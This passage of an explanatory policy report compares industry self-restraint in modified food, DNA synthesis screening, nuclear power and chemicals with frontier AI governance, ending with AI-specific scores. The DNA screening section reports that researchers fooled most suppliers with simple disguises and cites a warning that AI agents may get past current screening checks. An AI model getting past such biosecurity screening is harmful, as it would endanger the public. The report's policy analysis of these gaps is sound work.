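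The FDA can also act against unsafe food after it goes on sale. A new substance in food may legally count as an additive, which does need approval in advance, so a developer that skipped the consultation would risk learning after launch that it had broken the law. A consultation is a small burden compared with that risk. Few companies could afford to develop such crops in the 1990s, so the FDA could easily notice if one of them skipped the consultation.

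One weakness of the system is that the public can see little of it. Public meetings showed considerable support for a more open and compulsory process, so the FDA proposed one in January 2001. Its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) would have required developers to submit data and information at least 120 days before selling the food. The FDA published the proposal two days before a new president took office and never put it into force. In 2012 the agency was still running consultations under guidance from 1997, and FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* still lists the consultation programme, along with voluntary meetings about genome-edited plants.

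The system therefore stayed voluntary despite an attempt to make it compulsory, perhaps because nearly everyone was already taking part and a law would have changed little. But other agencies license parts of the business. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency must approve crops that produce their own pesticide. In 2000, StarLink maize, which the agency had approved only for animal feed, was found in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Because consultation works alongside these compulsory rules, its record is weak evidence of how a voluntary system would do without them.

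### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. A supplier screens an order by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert examines the order and the supplier checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

Fear of terrorism and bad law both encouraged DNA suppliers to screen orders. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the supplier Blue Heron tested screening software after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University in New York showed that they could build a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition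 arguably covered the harmless virus used in the vaccine, and suppliers worried that they might help to commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That summer seven DNA suppliers formed a consortium to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible regulation before a disaster led to worse rules. This partly fits the theory of regulatory threat, but the suppliers were trying to shape regulation more than prevent it. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

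Three years later, competition nearly lowered the standard. A group of German suppliers was finishing a code that required human experts to review suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers instead proposed an automatic check against a fixed list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics pointed out that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and the two manufacturers withdrew the plan within months. In November 2009 they helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol requires expert review. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2015 report found widespread compliance.

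The commitment spread less well beyond the leading companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide had screening that outsiders could identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Cost is one obstacle, because the price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of having an expert examine an order.

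Screening can also fail at companies that do it. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that scientists have found better ways to assemble genomes from very short pieces, so screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They add that AI agents may be able to get past many current checks. All three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

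Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even then, someone who picked suppliers at random would find one that did not screen after approaching only five, on average. But the first four could notice and report the order. Partial coverage is therefore much more useful if suppliers report suspicious customers as well as refusing them, and if criminals cannot tell which suppliers screen.

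### The move towards compulsory screening

The US government has so far enforced screening through conditions on federal funding, as it did with the guidelines for recombinant DNA. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

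The policy is considerably stricter, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding may buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. NIST will test both the software and the suppliers rather than rely on the suppliers' assurances.

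The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. These machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

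Privately funded buyers remain outside it, and they account for an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that serves only private customers can still skip screening and charge less. Certification may even help criminals find such suppliers, because honest researchers need to know which suppliers are certified and criminals can use the same information.

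Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could help close this gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the Senate bill would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and simulated attacks on suppliers' systems. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both expire with the current Congress in January. NTI wants legislators to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

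Many of the companies that would have to obey a mandatory screening law support it. In June, American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law would stop careless competitors from undercutting the suppliers that already screen, though Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture. It would put little burden on AI developers, since the new duties would fall on another industry.

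The EU is considering a law that would make screening compulsory and allow fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Britain has voluntary guidance, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could still have a large effect abroad, because American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases worldwide and foreign suppliers want their business. BGI, a large Chinese supplier, already belongs to the international consortium and says it screens its orders.

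### Which conditions went with lasting restraint

| Case | Number of actors | Shared exposure to one member's accident | Outside checks | Penalties | Regulator in reserve | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories at first | High; an outbreak could have stopped the whole field | None during the pause; NIH oversight from 1976 | None during the pause; then loss of funding | The NIH, for federally funded work | The pause held for seven months, until guidelines replaced it |
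| Chemicals | Nearly 200 member companies | High, mainly for reputation | None at first; audits later | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Environmental regulators, which did not enforce the codes | The programme survived, but early members improved more slowly than outsiders |
| Nuclear power | About 50 companies | Very high | INPO teams and the NRC | Insurance trouble, pressure from peers, NRC fines and shutdowns | The NRC, with full licensing powers | Since 1979 |
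| Modified food | A few large developers at first | Moderate | The FDA reviews the developer's summary | None for skipping consultation; liability for unsafe food | The FDA, after sale; other agencies before it | Since 1994 |
| DNA synthesis | More than 700 suppliers | Moderate | Little before NIST testing | Little before the 2026 policy; then loss of federally funded customers | Only partial, through funding and controls on dangerous organisms | Since 2009 among large suppliers, but not across the market |

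Restraint lasted longest in nuclear power and modified food, where an outside body examined each company's work and a regulator could act if something went wrong. The clearest evidence of failure comes from the chemical industry, where companies had a strong shared reason to behave well but at first nobody checked on them or punished them. In the Tuck School article, King similarly finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

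Penalties for refusing to take part seem less important when taking part is easy and useful. Developers of genetically modified food can legally skip the consultation, but completing it gives them evidence to use in court. Having few actors probably helps too, because it is easy to notice when one doesn't take part. DNA suppliers in a small consortium maintained a good standard, while hundreds of companies outside it made their own choices.

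Only the biologists paused some of their work for months, and they had no product to sell. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and DNA suppliers kept trading while they took precautions. None of the five cases shows a group of competing companies voluntarily keeping a finished, profitable product off the market for long.

These comparisons cannot establish what causes restraint to last. Even if each of the five conditions were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table contains only five cases. The conditions also tend to occur together. A frightening accident can create a shared danger, a stronger regulator and an industry inspectorate at once, as Three Mile Island did. The choice of cases is also biased, because historians write about famous successes and failures, while a promise that companies quietly dropped after a few months may leave few records.

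### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI scores best on the number of actors. A fair score for the leading American companies is good, because only six companies signed the White House accord, few enough for each to notice what the others do. A fair score for the world is moderate, because Chinese open-weight models can undo the benefit of American restraint within months.

AI developers are moderately exposed to one another's troubles. The government's order against Anthropic in June affected OpenAI's next launch within two weeks. But AI developers have less reason to help competitors avoid trouble than electric utilities did in 1979, because they can take each other's customers. Anthropic's customers were free to switch to a rival while its models were offline. Most utilities had local monopolies and could not gain customers from another utility's accident. AI companies also have no common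 insurance fund like the one for reactors.

Outside checks are also moderate and improving. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk report, and the accord calls for an independent audit of every signatory. These checks are already stronger than Responsible Care's were in its first decade, but weaker than INPO's, because no single body evaluates all developers by the same standard and shows their chief executives how they rank.

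The accord's penalties are weak because the other signatories cannot fine a developer that breaks it or cut off its insurance. The companies' uneven record on the 2023 White House commitments resembles that of early Responsible Care, whose members could claim credit for a promise without fully keeping it. Large customers or insurers could penalize developers without a new law by refusing to deal with any that fail an audit.

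The score for a regulator in reserve is moderate. The Commerce Department can force a hosted model offline, as the NRC can shut down a reactor. But a nuclear operator can learn from the NRC's standards what it must do to keep its plant running. The Commerce Department has published no comparable standard for AI models, so its power gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with officials but doesn't show them which precautions to take.
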